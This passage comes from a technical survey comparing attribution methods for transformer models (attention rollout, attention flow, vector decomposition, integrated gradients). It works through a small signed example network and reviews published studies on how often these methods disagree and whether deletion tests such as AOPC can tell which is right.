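Edges run only from earlier nodes to later ones, so every path is finite. If the longest path has $n$ steps, $\bar{A}^{n+1}$ is zero and the sum $I + \bar{A} + \cdots + \bar{A}^n$ is the inverse of $I - \bar{A}$. Subtracting $I$ removes the path of length zero from each node to itself.

This is rollout's product rule on a graph with skip connections, which are edges that jump over layers. In the worked network, every path from an input to o has two steps, so only $\bar{A}^2$ contributes, and it gives the same scores as rollout, 0.30, 0.24 and 0.46. If o instead takes half of its input directly from A and its other links are halved, the series gives A a score of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.65. Rollout gives the same score if we add a fourth middle node that copies A and connect it to o with a weight of 0.5. The identity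 matrix in rollout's layer maps has a similar effect.

To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues weight each output token by its probability and keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They describe the thresholds as arbitrary choices that balance detail against readability.

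In the signed worked network, the rule gives m1 an influence of 0.60 and m2 and m3 0.20 each, and it gives the inputs the same scores as rollout does. An 80% threshold keeps m1 and the three inputs but drops m2 and m3, the only nodes that lower the output. Each edge in the pruned graph is correct, but C's only path to o contributes +0.18, so C appears to raise the output although its true contribution is −0.10.

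The measure is fairly good at finding nodes that affect the output. Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the output probabilities changed. Influence predicted the size of this change best, followed by the feature's direct edge to the output and then its activation. Between pairs of features, influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature on the later one. But these tests compared only the sizes of the effects, so they can't show whether a feature with high influence helps or hinders the output.

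Later work has mostly kept the absolute values. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in diffusion models, uses the same normalization and inverse. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), a study of language-model failures, does not sum over paths and instead prunes each pair of layers separately. One version of this pruning keeps a fixed share of the total absolute relevance. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines influence as signed but selects features by its absolute value, keeping the smallest set that reaches 95% of the total.

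### Composing signed shares

To keep the signs, one has to divide by a different total. The effect of node s on node u by way of t is

$$a_s\, w_{s \to t}\, w_{t \to u} = \frac{A_{s \to t}\, A_{t \to u}}{a_t}.$$

Leaving out constants, an active feature's activation equals the sum of its incoming edges, so dividing by $a_t$ divides each edge by the signed total. In the worked network, o's shares become 3, −1 and −1 instead of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Multiplying down to the inputs gives shares of 1.5, 0 and −0.5, and multiplying these by the output of 0.2 gives back 0.30, 0 and −0.10.

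Shares become very large when the signed total is close to zero. This is harmless in a linear graph, because a node whose value is close to zero also passes little on. It becomes a problem when a method gives a node a lot of credit despite its small value. Chen and colleagues trace credit through the matching scores that determine attention weights as well as through the content that attention moves. A matching score close to zero can still produce a substantial attention weight and so receive substantial credit. Dividing that credit by the score then produces a very large share.

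Their remedy is to limit how small the denominator can get. If the contributions are $r_i$, they divide by

$$\text{sign}\Bigl(\sum_i r_i\Bigr) \cdot \max\Bigl(\bigl\lvert \textstyle\sum_i r_i \bigr\rvert,\; \beta \sum_i \lvert r_i \rvert\Bigr),$$

with β = 0.8. On 15 short texts, they checked whether removing highly ranked tokens first hurt the prediction more than removing low-ranked tokens first. With no limit (β = 0), it did so for 53% of the texts, about what a random ranking would achieve. With any β from 0.2 to 2, it did so for all of them.

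The limit breaks completeness. For o in the worked network, it raises the denominator from 0.2 to 0.8, and the shares become 0.75, −0.25 and −0.25, which sum to 0.25 instead of 1. All three inputs shrink by the same factor here, so their ranking stays the same. In a deep model, the limit affects some nodes more than others and can change the ranking.

Keeping the whole calculation linear also avoids the problem. *ADAG* (2026), a system that writes descriptions of attribution graphs, multiplies activations by gradients in a linearised replacement model. At any layer, the signed products for all positions add up exactly to the output logit.

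### Routes that ignore opposition

In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) select links by a threshold instead of multiplying them. They start from the representation that produces the prediction, keep each incoming link whose importance exceeds the threshold, and repeat this for the nodes they reach until they arrive at the inputs. A token is therefore included exactly when every link on at least one of its paths exceeds the threshold. Equivalently, its widest path must exceed the threshold, where a path's width is the importance of its weakest link. Many weak links can all be removed even if together they carry a lot of information.

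They measure the importance of a link with ALTI's distance-based score. A vector that points away from the sum scores zero, so the score does not record opposition. A vector that supports the sum can also score zero. If the three contributions to o are one-dimensional vectors of 0.6, −0.2 and −0.2, their sum is 0.2. The two negative ones score zero, but so does 0.6, because its distance from the sum is 0.4 and the sum's length is only 0.2. In one dimension, any contribution more than twice as large as the net scores zero. A real representation has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so all the links are unlikely to score zero at once, but heavy cancellation still lowers the scores of supporting vectors.

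The method nevertheless recovers known circuits quickly. In one standard task, a model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". On GPT-2 small, the routes were mostly attention heads that earlier researchers had found by intervening in the model, along with some general-purpose heads. The general-purpose heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for similar sentences with three different names. Finding the routes for 50 examples took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on interventions.

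Like ALTI, the method can't show which answer a token supports. Chen and colleagues built token attributions from these scores and applied them to sentences with three different names. The third name received 7.2% of the credit for predicting itself and the same share for predicting the second name. AttnLRP, which keeps signs, gave it 54.5% for predicting itself and −4.3% for predicting the second name.

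### How much cancels in real models

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) measures how much opposing contributions affect the number of components that seem responsible for a prediction. A component is one unit of a feed-forward block or one channel of an attention head. Each component adds a vector to the last position's representation, and projecting that vector onto the predicted token's direction gives a signed contribution $\kappa_u$ to the logit. These contributions sum to a net $N$. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token had a median combined size of seven times the net. In Oskin's main model, which has the size and architecture of GPT-2 small, they were twenty times the net.

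To count the responsible components, Oskin ranked them and asked how many it takes to reach 90% of the total. The total can be the net, the sum of the positive contributions, or the sum of all absolute values. For the main model, these choices gave median counts of 53, 11,974 and 23,971 out of 46,080 components. Oskin also compared the net and absolute counts in twelve models trained by others, including these:

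| Model | Reaching 90% of the net | Reaching 90% of the absolute total |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 31 | 3,291 |
| GPT-2 124M | 81 | 21,390 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 162 | 122,212 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 191 | 210,394 |
| Mistral 7B | 330 | 194,783 |

Dividing by the net therefore reduces thousands or hundreds of thousands of components to dozens, or to a few hundred in the larger models.

Part of this reduction follows from arithmetic. If the opposing contributions total twenty times the net, the supporting ones total twenty-one times the net. Adding up the supporting contributions from the largest down and stopping at 0.9 times the net covers only about 4% of the support. This attributes the prediction to the largest contributors and treats the other 96% as cancelling against the opposition. Pairing the opposition with the largest contributors instead would give the same sum, so only an experiment can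 show whether the prediction should be attributed to them.

Oskin's experiments give them some support. Removing a median of 13 top-ranked components changed the main model's prediction, while removing the same number at random rarely did. Ranking by signed contributions also gave more targeted results than ranking by absolute values. After 16 components were removed, the predicted token's logit fell by 5.1 times the average change in other logits with the signed ranking and 2.9 times with the absolute one. But removing top-ranked components lowered the logit by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions, because the remaining components changed their outputs and made up for part of the loss.

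The ranking does less well at finding components that can produce the answer by themselves. A search that was given the answer found sets of about eight components that reproduced the prediction with everything else at that position set to zero. The eight highest-ranked components did so in only 7% of cases, even though setting the others to zero makes the test easier by also removing the contributions that oppose the answer. In another test, Oskin kept only the components that reach 90% of the net. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the other components' outputs were replaced with zeros, 5% when they were replaced with their averages, and 3% when they were replaced with the same components' outputs on another text.

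### Why maximum flow does not fit

Oskin's counts include only what each component writes directly to the output. As a next step, Oskin suggests ranking components by their total influence along all paths. Attention flow already combines overlapping paths, but Oskin argues that it doesn't suit signed contributions because capacities can't be negative and a maximum flow measures how much could pass through a network rather than how much arrives.

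In the signed worked network, using absolute values as capacities gives the same flow scores as before: 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Removing the negative links gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Both versions score C higher than B, although B contributes nothing and C lowers the output. We could compute separate flows for the positive and negative paths and subtract them, but then B would score 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 instead of 0. Each flow is an upper limit on what its paths could carry, and the difference between two upper limits doesn't estimate the difference between the actual amounts.

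Oskin also points out that overlapping paths need no special treatment when contributions are signed and linear. The link from m1 to o contributes 0.6 and belongs to one path from each input. Multiplying 0.6 by the inputs' shares of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.3, 0.12 and 0.18, which add up to 0.6, so nothing is counted twice. The effects of interventions do not add up like this, because removing some components changes how the remaining ones behave.

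### Opposition as part of the explanation

A small net contribution may hide a mechanism worth knowing about. If a model first raises the score of "John" and then suppresses it in favour of "Mary", an explanation that lists only the support for "Mary" leaves out how the model arrived at its answer.

Oskin argues that most of the opposing mass is a by-product of moving information between layers and keeping many concepts in one shared space, rather than opposition of this kind. To test this, Oskin collected pairs of positions in ordinary text that shared their last four tokens but led to different confident predictions. If components specifically suppress the losing token, it should face more opposition than a token that was merely a competitor. In six models, the ratio of opposition to support was nearly the same for both, differing by at most 0.02. Removing the eight components that most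 strongly opposed a token raised the logit by about as much for the losing token as for the competitor.

Chen and colleagues found suppression in the task with repeated names. The second mention of "John" should count against "John" as the answer, and in three of five Pythia language models its credit for that answer was negative, at −18%, −40% and −29% of the total positive credit. In the other two it was slightly positive, but in all five it was far below the credit of the first mention. This agrees with earlier intervention experiments on GPT-2 small, in which researchers found heads that detect the repeated name and make later heads less likely to copy it.

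These findings are compatible because the suppressing heads act by changing where later heads attend, while Oskin counts only what a component writes directly to the output. A few components that suppress a particular answer could also be hard to see among thousands that oppose every token equally. Dividing by the net is therefore a reasonable way to set aside general opposition, but it may also set aside the step that determined which of two answers the model gave.

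Cancellation can also cause methods that estimate signed effects with gradients to miss important components. *AtP* (2024) studies components whose direct effect on the output and indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs. In one case, the direct effect was 12.2 times the total, so the indirect effect must have been −11.2 times the total. A modest error in estimating either effect can then bring their small sum close to zero, making the component appear unimportant. Setting the gradient to zero at one of the later layers breaks the cancellation, and doing so recovered several components that the ordinary estimate had missed.

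## How often the rules disagree on the same model

Two attributions of the same output can conflict in three ways. They can rank different inputs first, agree on the top input but order the others differently, or give an input opposite signs, so that the input supports the output in one attribution and opposes it in the other.

Disagreements about the top-ranked input matter to someone who wants to know what decided a prediction, while disagreements about the lowest-ranked inputs matter when a program drops unimportant tokens to save computation.

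To compare the top inputs, researchers count how many of the k highest-ranked inputs two attributions share. To compare whole orders, they use a rank correlation. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. Kendall's version, written τ, goes through all pairs of inputs:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

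Both versions are 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

### The rules on the worked network

The table below lists the scores for two versions of the worked network. In the two-dimensional version, the second layer drops the coordinate that holds A's vector. In the signed version, the links from m2 and m3 to the output are negative.

| Rule | A | B | C | A, signed | B, signed | C, signed |
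|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Attention flow | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Map summation | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Vector decomposition | 0 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.10 |

Rollout, attention flow and map summation give the same scores for both versions because here they use only the link sizes, which are the same in both.

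In the two-dimensional version, every rule ranks C first, although map summation ties A with it. Rollout and attention flow rank A and B in opposite orders but match on the other two pairs, so their τ is 1/3. Two rules can have a perfect rank correlation and still differ on whether an input contributed at all. Attention flow and vector decomposition produce the same order, with a τ of 1, but attention flow gives A a score of 0.5 and vector decomposition gives it 0.

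The signed version contains all three conflicts. Rollout and attention flow rank C first, while vector decomposition ranks it last. Attention flow's order is the exact reverse of vector decomposition's, so τ is −1. For rollout and vector decomposition, τ is −1/3. But if we rank vector decomposition's scores by absolute value, C moves above B, and the correlation with rollout becomes +1/3. The result of a comparison can thus depend on how the researcher ranks negative scores.

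Rollout cannot produce negative scores, so its 0.46 for C contradicts a contribution of −0.10 only if someone reads the 0.46 as support. Two methods can disagree on sign only if both can produce positive and negative scores, as with two versions of DecompX that divide the model's biases among the inputs by different formulas.

### Where agreement is certain

In a one-layer model, rollout and attention flow both return the output's row of the layer map, and so does map summation if it uses only that row. Once the model has a second layer, this agreement is no longer guaranteed, as the worked network shows. Attention flow's score for an input is still never below rollout's, but the two rules can rank the inputs differently.

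Vector decomposition and integrated gradients give identical scores in a linear network without biases if the baseline is zero. Changing the baseline alone can make their scores differ. When the average of the inputs replaced the zero baseline in the two-dimensional network, the scores kept the same order, but A went from irrelevant to harmful.

Rollout matches vector decomposition only under stricter conditions. The layer maps must be the weights the model actually applies, each layer must otherwise leave every vector unchanged, and the input vectors must have the same norm. A trained transformer meets none of these conditions exactly.

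Rules can also nearly agree when nothing guarantees it. Multiplying small maps gives nearly the same result as adding them. This may be why GenAtt performed similarly on image models to its summed version, which produces the same maps as Grad-SAM.

### Rollout and flow on shared attention weights

Abnar and Zuidema's 2020 experiments remain useful because they change only the rule. Their main model, which has six layers and predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural, is right 96% of the time.

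The middle columns below give each rule's average Spearman correlation with ablation (blanking out one token at a time) over 2,000 sentences. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the possible range of the correlation between rollout and attention flow.

| Layer | Rollout and ablation | Flow and ablation | Possible correlation of rollout and flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | −0.80 to 1.00 |
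| 2 | 0.38 | 0.44 | −0.66 to 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.70 | −0.26 to 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.70 | −0.13 to 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.71 | −0.01 to 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.70 | −0.01 to 1.00 |

Attention flow's clear lead at layer 3 had disappeared by layer 6, but this does not show that the two rules had converged on the same answer.

A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, once we have subtracted each list's average. A correlation of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Two lists that each lie 45 degrees from a third may coincide, or they may lie on opposite sides of it, 90 degrees apart, in which case their correlation is zero. In general, if two lists have correlations $r_1$ and $r_2$ with a third, their correlation with each other lies between

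$$r_1 r_2 - \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)} \quad \text{and} \quad r_1 r_2 + \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}.$$

The same limits hold for averages over many sentences.

Each rule's correlation with ablation shows little about how well the two rules agree. At layer 1 the rules are identical, so their correlation with each other is exactly 1, but their correlations with ablation would also allow −0.80. At layer 6, rollout and attention flow could order the tokens identically or have nothing in common beyond what they share with ablation. Only a clear difference between the two correlations with ablation, as at layer 3, proves that the rules disagree, and even then only that their correlation with each other is below 0.97.

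Abnar and Zuidema did not report the correlation between rollout and attention flow for either model. On DistilBERT, the two rules' last-layer correlations with gradients are 0.13 and 0.14, so their correlation with each other could be anywhere from −0.96 to 1.

The example sentences show both agreement and conflict. In "the article on NNP large systems", where NNP stands for a proper noun, both rules gave fairly high weight to the subject, "article", and to the misleading plural "systems". In a sentence the model got wrong, both gave high weight to a plural noun that was not the subject.

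They also had BERT fill in a missing pronoun, "his" or "her", and checked which of two people each rule connected to the gap. In "The author talked to Sara about … book", rollout and attention flow both matched BERT's prediction. In "Mary convinced John of … love", only attention flow did, so the two rules disagreed about which person was more important even though they used the same layer maps. Such conflicts therefore occur in a trained model, but two sentences are too few to estimate how often.

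### Rank correlations on text classifiers

Neely, Schouten and colleagues compared attributions directly in *Order in the Court* (2021) and its extended version, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), by computing Kendall's τ between pairs of methods on DistilBERT. They trained the model three times on each of five tasks and explained 500 test examples for each trained model. The tasks involved classifying film reviews (SST-2 and IMDb), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and SNLI), and judging whether two questions are duplicates (Quora).

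The table gives the average correlation of integrated gradients with four other methods, including Grad-SHAP, a close relative.

| | Rollout | Attention flow | DeepLIFT | Grad-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| IMDb | 0.18 | – | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| MNLI | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| SNLI | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Quora | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.47 |

A τ of 0.05 means that two methods put 52.5% of token pairs in the same order, hardly more than chance. A τ of 0.19 means 59.5%. These τ values are averages, and individual sentences vary widely around them. On SST-2, the correlation between rollout and integrated gradients had a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.17, so it was probably negative for a large minority of sentences.

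The attention flow figure for Quora, a correlation of 0.24 with integrated gradients, is probably a mistake. On the other tasks, attention flow's correlation with integrated gradients is close to its correlation with Grad-SHAP, but on Quora the Grad-SHAP value is only 0.02. Attention flow's correlations with DeepLIFT and the related Deep-SHAP show the opposite mismatch, at 0.04 and 0.23. The values for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT appear to have been swapped, so the correct figure would be about 0.04. The IMDb entry is missing because attention flow took too long on the longer reviews.

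These comparisons change the layer maps as well as the rule. Rollout and attention flow use only attention weights, whereas integrated gradients accounts for the whole model, including the feed-forward blocks and the chosen class. We therefore can't attribute the low correlations to multiplication or maximum flow. The experiments also don't include a correlation between rollout and attention flow. Their similar correlations with DeepLIFT (0.24 and 0.22 on MNLI) are compatible with almost any correlation between the two, because Kendall's τ is subject to the same limits as Spearman's ρ.

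In the Grad-SHAP column, the values for two closely related methods are only 0.39 to 0.55 on DistilBERT, so we shouldn't expect values near 1 from rules that differ in their basic assumptions.

The DeepLIFT column is more relevant to how layer contributions are combined. Both DeepLIFT and integrated gradients compare the text with a baseline of padding tokens and assign credit through the whole model. But DeepLIFT computes each layer's slope before combining it with the others, while integrated gradients combines the layers' derivatives at each point on the path. Their correlation was between 0.05 and 0.22 on DistilBERT, and between 0.25 and 0.87 on a bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of model that reads the text word by word in both directions. The low values on DistilBERT fit the earlier finding by Ancona and colleagues that DeepLIFT differs from integrated gradients in networks that multiply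 activations. However, an LSTM also multiplies activations, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The LSTM has a single attention layer, so Neely and colleagues could use its attention weights without rollout. The average correlation between these weights and the other methods was 0.18, compared with 0.17 for rollout on DistilBERT. Agreement was therefore poor even when there were no layers to combine, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from using attention weights at all. However, the LSTM has already mixed information from different words before the attention layer.

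Methods other than rollout also disagreed on DistilBERT. Those that don't use attention had an average correlation of only 0.11 with one another, excluding pairs that share an algorithm. Neely and colleagues therefore argue against judging an attribution method by its agreement with others, as researchers had done in the debate over whether attention explains a model's predictions. If agreement were a sign of quality, at most one of these methods could be close to the ideal, and nobody could tell which. Several different rankings might also be equally reasonable. For example, if two words together create a contradiction, it isn't clear that either is more important.

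Agreement can also come from a shared bias. In the earlier example of three tokens that attend equally to themselves and all earlier tokens, rollout and attention flow both rank the tokens from first to last. Their τ is 1, but the order comes from the causal mask and would be the same for any three tokens.

### Agreement among the top inputs

Two methods can agree on the most important inputs and still have a low rank correlation. Suppose they rank the same two tokens first and second in a sentence of 20, then order the other 18 at random. Of the 190 pairs of tokens, the methods order all 37 that include a top token the same way, and about half of the remaining 153. Kendall's τ is then about 37/190, or 0.19, which is as high as any of rollout's correlations with integrated gradients in the table above.

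Neely and colleagues give two examples with almost the same correlation in which a reader would see very different levels of agreement. For one film review, the average τ over all pairs of methods was 0.01, but almost every method except integrated gradients highlighted the word "technically". For a sentence pair from MNLI, the average was 0.05, and the methods highlighted different words.

Biccari and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement in their models, which predict age from 72 metabolic and clinical variables. They compared rollout with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, in this case 256 people from the test set. For rollout, they summed each variable's contributions to all positions, which suits these models because they average over the positions before predicting an age. Both rankings are for the whole test set rather than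 for individual people.

Averaged over three training runs, the two methods shared between 50% and 78% of their six highest-ranked variables, depending on the model's depth. Random choice would give about 8%. A better control uses principal component analysis to rank the variables by how much they vary in the data, without using the model. This ranking shared about a third of its top six variables with expected gradients.

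Over all 72 variables, however, the Spearman correlation between rollout and expected gradients was close to zero at every depth. Random variation between training runs can't explain this, because rollout's rankings from different runs had correlations of about 0.65 to 0.80, and expected gradients' rankings were even more stable. But a correlation over 72 variables is not very sensitive to agreement on the top few. If two methods shared all six top variables and were otherwise random, the expected correlation would be only 0.23. On a synthetic dataset with 18 variables, the correlation was moderately positive at several depths.

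Both the rule and the layer maps changed, as in the DistilBERT experiments. Biccari and colleagues also warn that the overlap depends on using six variables as the cut-off.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, studied this choice of cut-off. They trained DistilBERT on a version of SNLI in which people had marked the words that justified each answer, and compared six attribution methods, including integrated gradients but neither rollout nor attention flow. For two methods whose top k tokens have o tokens in common, their agreement score is

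$$\frac{k}{2k - o},$$

which is 0.5 if the methods share no top tokens and 1 if they share all of them. With k = 4 and two shared tokens, it is 0.67.

Agreement on the top k tokens usually rose with k, as it must eventually. Even two random rankings of a text of average length (21 tokens) are expected to share 19% of their top 4 and 52% of their top 11. But the increase differed between methods. LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered texts, agreed well with a SHAP method even for very small k. Every comparison that involved integrated gradients or gradient times input was in the group with the least agreement. Studies that use different values of k, such as 2 and 10, can therefore report different levels of disagreement for the same attributions.

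Kamp and colleagues suggest choosing k separately for each text and method by counting the peaks, which are tokens that score above both neighbours and above the text's average. Integrated gradients had 7.3 peaks on average, and the SHAP method had 4.5. Selecting the peaks increased the agreement of integrated gradients with the other methods by no more than 0.04 compared with a fixed k of 1 to 4, and didn't increase it compared with a k of 5. One reason for using peaks is that neighbouring words often belong to the same phrase. If one method's second choice is "man" and another's is "suit", the methods disagree under an exact comparison, even though both words come from "a man in a suit".

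Attention flow scores tend to bunch together near the maximum, so small numerical differences can determine the order of the top tokens. A disagreement between attention flow and another rule may therefore reflect a near-tie rather than a real difference in their attributions.

### Comparisons on newer models

Most comparisons on newer models score each method against an outside measure, such as human behaviour or the effect of removing a token. As with layer 3 in Abnar and Zuidema's experiment, a large difference in these scores can prove that two methods disagree, but methods with equal scores may still disagree.

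*Through Their Eyes* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied rollout, AttnLRP and GLIMPSE to two vision-language models with about 4 billion parameters each, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. GLIMPSE combines attention weights with gradients across layers. Given a screen with 15 film posters, the models had to predict which one a particular person would choose. Each method scored every poster, and the researchers compared these scores with recordings of where people looked and clicked.

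Before any further training, GLIMPSE's top-ranked poster in Qwen3-VL was the one the person clicked in 11 of 76 test sessions, compared with 7 for rollout and 3 for AttnLRP. GLIMPSE and AttnLRP therefore ranked different posters first in at least 8 sessions (11%), and rollout differed from each of them in at least 4. The true numbers could be far higher, because two methods can both miss the clicked poster and still choose different ones. For InternVL3.5, the counts were 3, 3 and 4, so the methods must have disagreed in at least one session.

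These figures don't show which method describes the model best. A random choice would match about 5 of the 76 clicks, and a model that fails to predict what people choose may well have relied on posters those people ignored. The methods also differed in both their rule and their layer maps, and Huang and colleagues say the methods' absolute scores are not directly comparable.

You and colleagues measured how well attributions on BERT correlate with the effect of removing single tokens. On SST, the correlation was 0.52 for relevance propagation with fixed attention weights, the counterpart of vector decomposition, and −0.05 for integrated gradients. By the formula above, the correlation between the two methods was at most 0.83. On IMDb, the values were 0.26 and 0.00, which give an upper limit of 0.97.

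In a linear network without biases and with a zero baseline, all these correlations would be 1. They are lower on SST, so the two rules give different attributions on a trained transformer. This result does not show how much of the difference comes from BERT's nonlinear parts, including attention weights that change along the path, and how much comes from the choice of baseline.

A larger benchmark, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 attribution methods on eight image models but left out two of the rules, attention flow and vector decomposition. It scored the methods for faithfulness, localization, robustness, complexity and computing time. Rollout, AttnLRP and integrated gradients all ran on the standard vision transformer ViT-B/16. Rollout and AttnLRP could not run on the other six transformer variants, which lack a [CLS] position that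 attends to the whole image, so rollout cannot be compared with integrated gradients on those models.

Comparisons usually omit attention flow because it takes a lot of computation. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) leaves it out of its experiments for this reason, and *AtMan* (2023) calls it too computationally intense for large language models. Rollout and attention flow are the easiest pair to compare fairly, since they can use the same maps, but few researchers have run them side by side since 2020.

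No published study appears to have applied all four rules to one trained model with the same layer maps. The studies described here differ in their models, their measures and the number of inputs they rank, so averaging their results would not give a meaningful overall rate of disagreement. There is no count of how often two rules give the same input opposite signs, because rank correlations and overlaps don't record signs.

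Such a study would be feasible on short texts. One could convert the lengths of the vectors that DecompX carries through each layer into layer maps, then apply rollout, attention flow and map summation to those maps. DecompX itself would give the vector decomposition for the same model. Integrated gradients does not use layer maps, but one could run it twice, once with the attention weights fixed and once with them free to change. The difference between the two runs would show how much of integrated gradients' disagreement with the other rules comes from tokens that change where the model attends.

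## Whether deletion tests can say which rule is right

When two rules rank the same tokens differently, researchers usually try to find out which one fits the model by changing the input, since comparing the rankings can't show this. They remove tokens in the order that an attribution gives and record the probability of the predicted class. If a token mattered to the prediction, removing it should make the model less confident.

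### Deletion, insertion and AOPC

A deletion test on images replaces pixels or patches, often with black, from the highest-ranked to the lowest. The score is the area under the curve of the model's class probability, and lower is better because the probability should fall early. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the pixels or patches in the same order, so a larger area is better.

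Studies of text more often report the AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve. For N texts, it is

$$\text{AOPC}(k) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Bigl[\, p(\hat{y} \mid x_i) - p(\hat{y} \mid \tilde{x}_i^{\,k}) \Bigr],$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class and $\tilde{x}_i^{\,k}$ is text i with its top-ranked k% of tokens masked. Researchers usually average this over several values of k. Some also average the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which gives more weight to very low ones. A fall from 0.9 to 0.09 and a fall from 0.9 to 0.009 differ by only 0.08 in AOPC, but their log scores are −2.3 and −4.6.

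We can run a small deletion test on the worked network by using its output in place of a probability, holding the attention weights fixed and replacing each removed input with zeros. Before any removal, the output is 1 in the two-dimensional version and 0.20 in the signed version. The last column averages the fall in output after one removal and the fall after two.

| Version and rule | Order of removal | Output after one | Output after two | AOPC |
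|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional, rollout | C, A, B | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Two-dimensional, attention flow | C, B, A | 0.36 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Two-dimensional, vector decomposition | C, B, A | 0.36 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Signed, rollout | C, A, B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Signed, attention flow | C, B, A | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Signed, vector decomposition | A, B, C | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.30 |

In the two-dimensional version, attention flow does as well as vector decomposition, even though it gives A a score of 0.5 when A contributes nothing. The test uses only the order of the inputs, so it can't detect scores of the wrong size. Attention flow also beats rollout in one version and loses to it in the other, although the two rules use the same link sizes in both versions. A rule can therefore win on one model because its errors happen to do little harm there.

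### Flow against rollout on five text classifiers

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht compared 14 attribution methods on BERT models for five tasks. Four of the tasks concern the sentiment of reviews (SST-2, IMDB, Yelp and Amazon), and the fifth is to sort news articles by topic (AG News). They masked 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the tokens. The average AOPC scores, where higher is better, include:

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
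|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Flow, attention weights | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Flow, attention times gradient | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |
| Sum, attention times gradient | 0.367 | 0.337 | 0.423 | 0.419 | 0.348 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.350 | 0.409 | 0.434 | 0.393 |

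With attention weights, flow beats rollout on four tasks, by 0.049 to 0.138, and loses on IMDB by 0.041. Rollout does worse than raw attention on every task except IMDB.

Changing flow's layer map to attention times gradient raises its IMDB score from 0.313 to 0.498, but gradients alone give 0.491. On the other four tasks, attention times gradient adds 0.031 to 0.056, which is less than the difference between rollout and flow on Yelp, Amazon and AG News. Integrated gradients scores below this version of flow on all five tasks, but by only 0.005 on Amazon and AG News.

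Rollout's win on IMDB depends on the measure. When Azarkhalili and Libbrecht masked the lowest-ranked tokens instead, which should hardly affect the prediction, the probability fell by 0.123 with rollout's ranking and only 0.061 with flow's. They also measured the classifiers' F1 scores after masking the highest-ranked tokens, where a lower score means the method found more important tokens. Flow did better on IMDB, with an F1 of 0.65 against rollout's 0.74. Rollout did better on AG News, with 0.61 against 0.64, although flow had the higher AOPC there.

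The benchmark may not have treated residual connections the same way for rollout and flow. Its flow network leaves them out. For rollout, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht adapted code by Qiang and colleagues, who describe rollout as simply using the attention weights. But rollout as Abnar and Zuidema defined it includes the residual connection, and so do common implementations such as *BERT orig lrp* and the library InterpretDL, which add an identity matrix to each layer's weights. Depending on whether the benchmark's code does the same, it either used different layer maps for rollout and flow or tested a reduced form of rollout.

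The flow network also starts from the whole top layer instead of [CLS] and uses the log barrier, so we can't use the difference between the rollout and flow rows to measure how much the composition rule matters.

Two other comparisons change fewer things at once. The two flow rows use the same network structure and barrier, so the difference between them comes from the layer map. The row for summed maps is the benchmark's version of Grad-SAM, which by its published formula uses the same maps as the flow row above it. Flow does better than the sum on all five tasks, by 0.161 on IMDB but only 0.006 on Yelp. This is the closest the benchmark comes to changing only the rule, and the result favours maximum flow over addition. The benchmark doesn't include the product of these maps.

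The results also vary between studies. On IMDB, AttCAT beat rollout by 0.528 to 0.331 in the experiments of Qiang and colleagues, but by only 0.371 to 0.354 in the later benchmark by Azarkhalili and Libbrecht. Qiang and colleagues deleted words from 2,000 reviews, while Azarkhalili and Libbrecht masked tokens in 5,000. Neither paper explains the discrepancy, which is larger than most of the differences between methods in the table.

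### An audit across vision architectures

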